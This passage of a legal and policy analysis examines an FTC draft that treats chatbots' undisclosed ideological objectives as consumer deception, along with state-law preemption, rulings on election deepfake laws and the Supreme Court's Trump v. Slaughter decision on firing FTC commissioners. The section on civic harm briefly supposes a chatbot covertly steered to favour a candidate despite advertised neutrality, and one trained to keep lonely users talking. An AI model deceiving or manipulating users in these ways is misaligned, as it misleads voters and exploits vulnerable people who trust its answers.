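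The argument that federal law overrides Colorado's is weaker. Sayyed points out that a company could adjust its system to satisfy Colorado and tell users it had done so. The FTC says adequate disclosure prevents deception, so the company could obey both laws. The privacy group EPIC adds in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that a company that ignores state protections is more likely to deceive consumers than one that follows them.

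### Objections to the deception theory

The FTC infers one promise from a whole industry's advertising. Sayyed thinks that many of the slogans it relies on are puffery, and that the agency's own 1983 test calls for evidence of how consumers understand them. The 90 percent figure suggests that people rely on AI answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about a model's training. Sayyed says the FTC bases its claim that companies are secretly distorting facts mainly on one news account of an employee's remarks. The agency could have used its 6(b) powers to collect evidence first, as it is doing for companion chatbots.

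The idea of a "best" answer is also a problem, because an official can check a date that a chatbot gives but can't establish the best advice about a marriage. Fentonmiller gives the example of Truthly, a chatbot that advertises a Catholic worldview and also promises to tell "the truth". It isn't clear whether disclosing that worldview would satisfy the FTC, because users might reasonably believe both statements.

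The most serious objection is that the draft is one-sided. Its examples concern "equity", historical injustice and left-wing ideology, while it exempts refusals to produce legally unprotected content and limits imposed for cybersecurity. Sayyed argues that a deception test can't depend on the politics of the hidden objective. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF warn that a future Commission could use the same theory against a model's answers about vaccines or climate science. They also fear that companies would change their models under informal pressure, without the FTC having to defend its theory in court.

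### What the draft offers on civic harm

Despite these problems, the draft offers the FTC's most direct theory yet for investigating covert political influence. Suppose a company advertises a neutral assistant but secretly instructs it to favor one candidate. FTC investigators could compare the advertisement with the instruction. They wouldn't have to decide which candidate deserved to win or show that any votes changed.

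The theory could also help with psychological harm. It covers undisclosed "ideological or other objectives", according to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington. A company that promises sound advice but trains its chatbot to keep lonely users talking might have such an objective, and the evidence would be in its training records.

But the draft would miss some of the civic errors that are easiest to prove. Grok's false claims about ballot deadlines in 2024 would probably count as hallucinations, unless someone had caused them deliberately. Disclosure is also a limited remedy, because a company could keep favoring a candidate as long as it told users. This approach respects free speech but may not help people who ignore the notice.

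Sayyed would limit the policy to claims that officials can verify, such as a claim that a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. That would be much safer, because an agency has less room to choose its targets by their politics when it starts from a specific promise and has documents showing that the company broke it. The FTC's current draft starts from a general expectation of accuracy, which gives commissioners a great deal of room to choose targets that way.

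### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress has repeatedly declined to block state AI laws, as the FTC's draft attempts to do. In the summer of 2025, senators voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have blocked them. That December, Republican leaders left a similar proposal out of the annual defense bill, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). Trump signed his executive order the following week. In it, he told advisers to leave child safety laws out of the override they would recommend to Congress.

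In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national law. It would override state laws on AI developers' liability, shield developers from lawsuits and ban government intervention in AI content, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). The ban on intervention is hard to reconcile with the FTC's draft. A broad shield from lawsuits could also end many of the cases that families and attorneys general have brought over chatbots, depending on how Congress wrote it.

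The administration asked Congress to pass the framework by the end of 2026. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create nationwide rules. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that no override of state law can succeed without this kind of bipartisan compromise. No general override appears to have become law by early December, so state investigators keep their powers for now.

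### Court rulings on election deepfake laws

Courts also limit state investigators, most clearly when states try to police political deepfakes. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor denounced the video and later signed two laws against election deepfakes. AB 2839 let anyone who received materially deceptive election content sue over it, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove such content when users reported it. Kohls sued, and Judge John Mendez struck down both laws in August 2025.

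In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California agreed that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But California's AB 2839 punished false content that could harm a candidate but not false content that could help one, which he considered viewpoint discrimination. The law also didn't fit the First Amendment exceptions for fraud and defamation, because it covered anything "reasonably likely" to hurt a candidate's chances, even if nobody had relied on the content or been injured.

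Mendez thought the state should have relied on fact-checking and counter-speech. He also rejected mandatory labels for parody because they would "kill the joke", according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. California appealed in September 2025, and no ruling on the appeal appears to be public. Kohls has also challenged Minnesota's deepfake law. In 2026 a federal court in Hawaii held that the First Amendment protects AI-generated political speech, a ruling the ACLU cites in its comment to the FTC.

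These rulings leave government much more room to act against lies about how to vote. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Such a ban could cover a robocall that gives a false deadline, but it usually wouldn't cover a chatbot's mistake about the deadline, because nobody intended to mislead voters.

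### Who can fire the investigators

The danger of political bias depends partly on who controls the agency. The FTC normally has five commissioners, three from the president's party and two from the other, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. In March 2025 Trump fired both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He wrote in his letters to them that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. As a result, no Democrat voted on the draft about AI accuracy.

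Federal law let a president remove an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this limit was unconstitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to control it. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on when it created dozens of agencies.

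Supporters can reasonably say that voters should be able to hold someone accountable for what a powerful agency does. That argument works fairly well for a case about a faulty age check, but badly for a chatbot's political answers, which are often about the president. A commissioner who investigated a chatbot for favoring the president could lose their job for it.

EU law takes the opposite approach with data protection authorities. The GDPR requires them to act with complete independence and bars their members from taking instructions from anyone. Members serve for at least four years, and a government can dismiss one only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken earlier EU rules on independence by ending its data protection supervisor's term early.

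Independence doesn't guarantee good investigations, as the complaints about Ireland's authority suggest, and governments can still influence these bodies through appointments and budgets. Not every institution that investigates chatbots in Europe has this protection, either. The European Commission, for example, is a political body whose president answers to the European Parliament and has to work with national governments.

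Congress could still make the FTC harder for one party to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a supermajority for important decisions, which could give minority-party commissioners a veto if the president appointed any. Congress might have a stronger case for protecting members of a new board from being fired at will if the board only investigated AI incidents and published its findings, since it would not make rules, decide cases or sue anyone. But the Court didn't define the limits of executive power, so Congress couldn't be sure the protection would survive.
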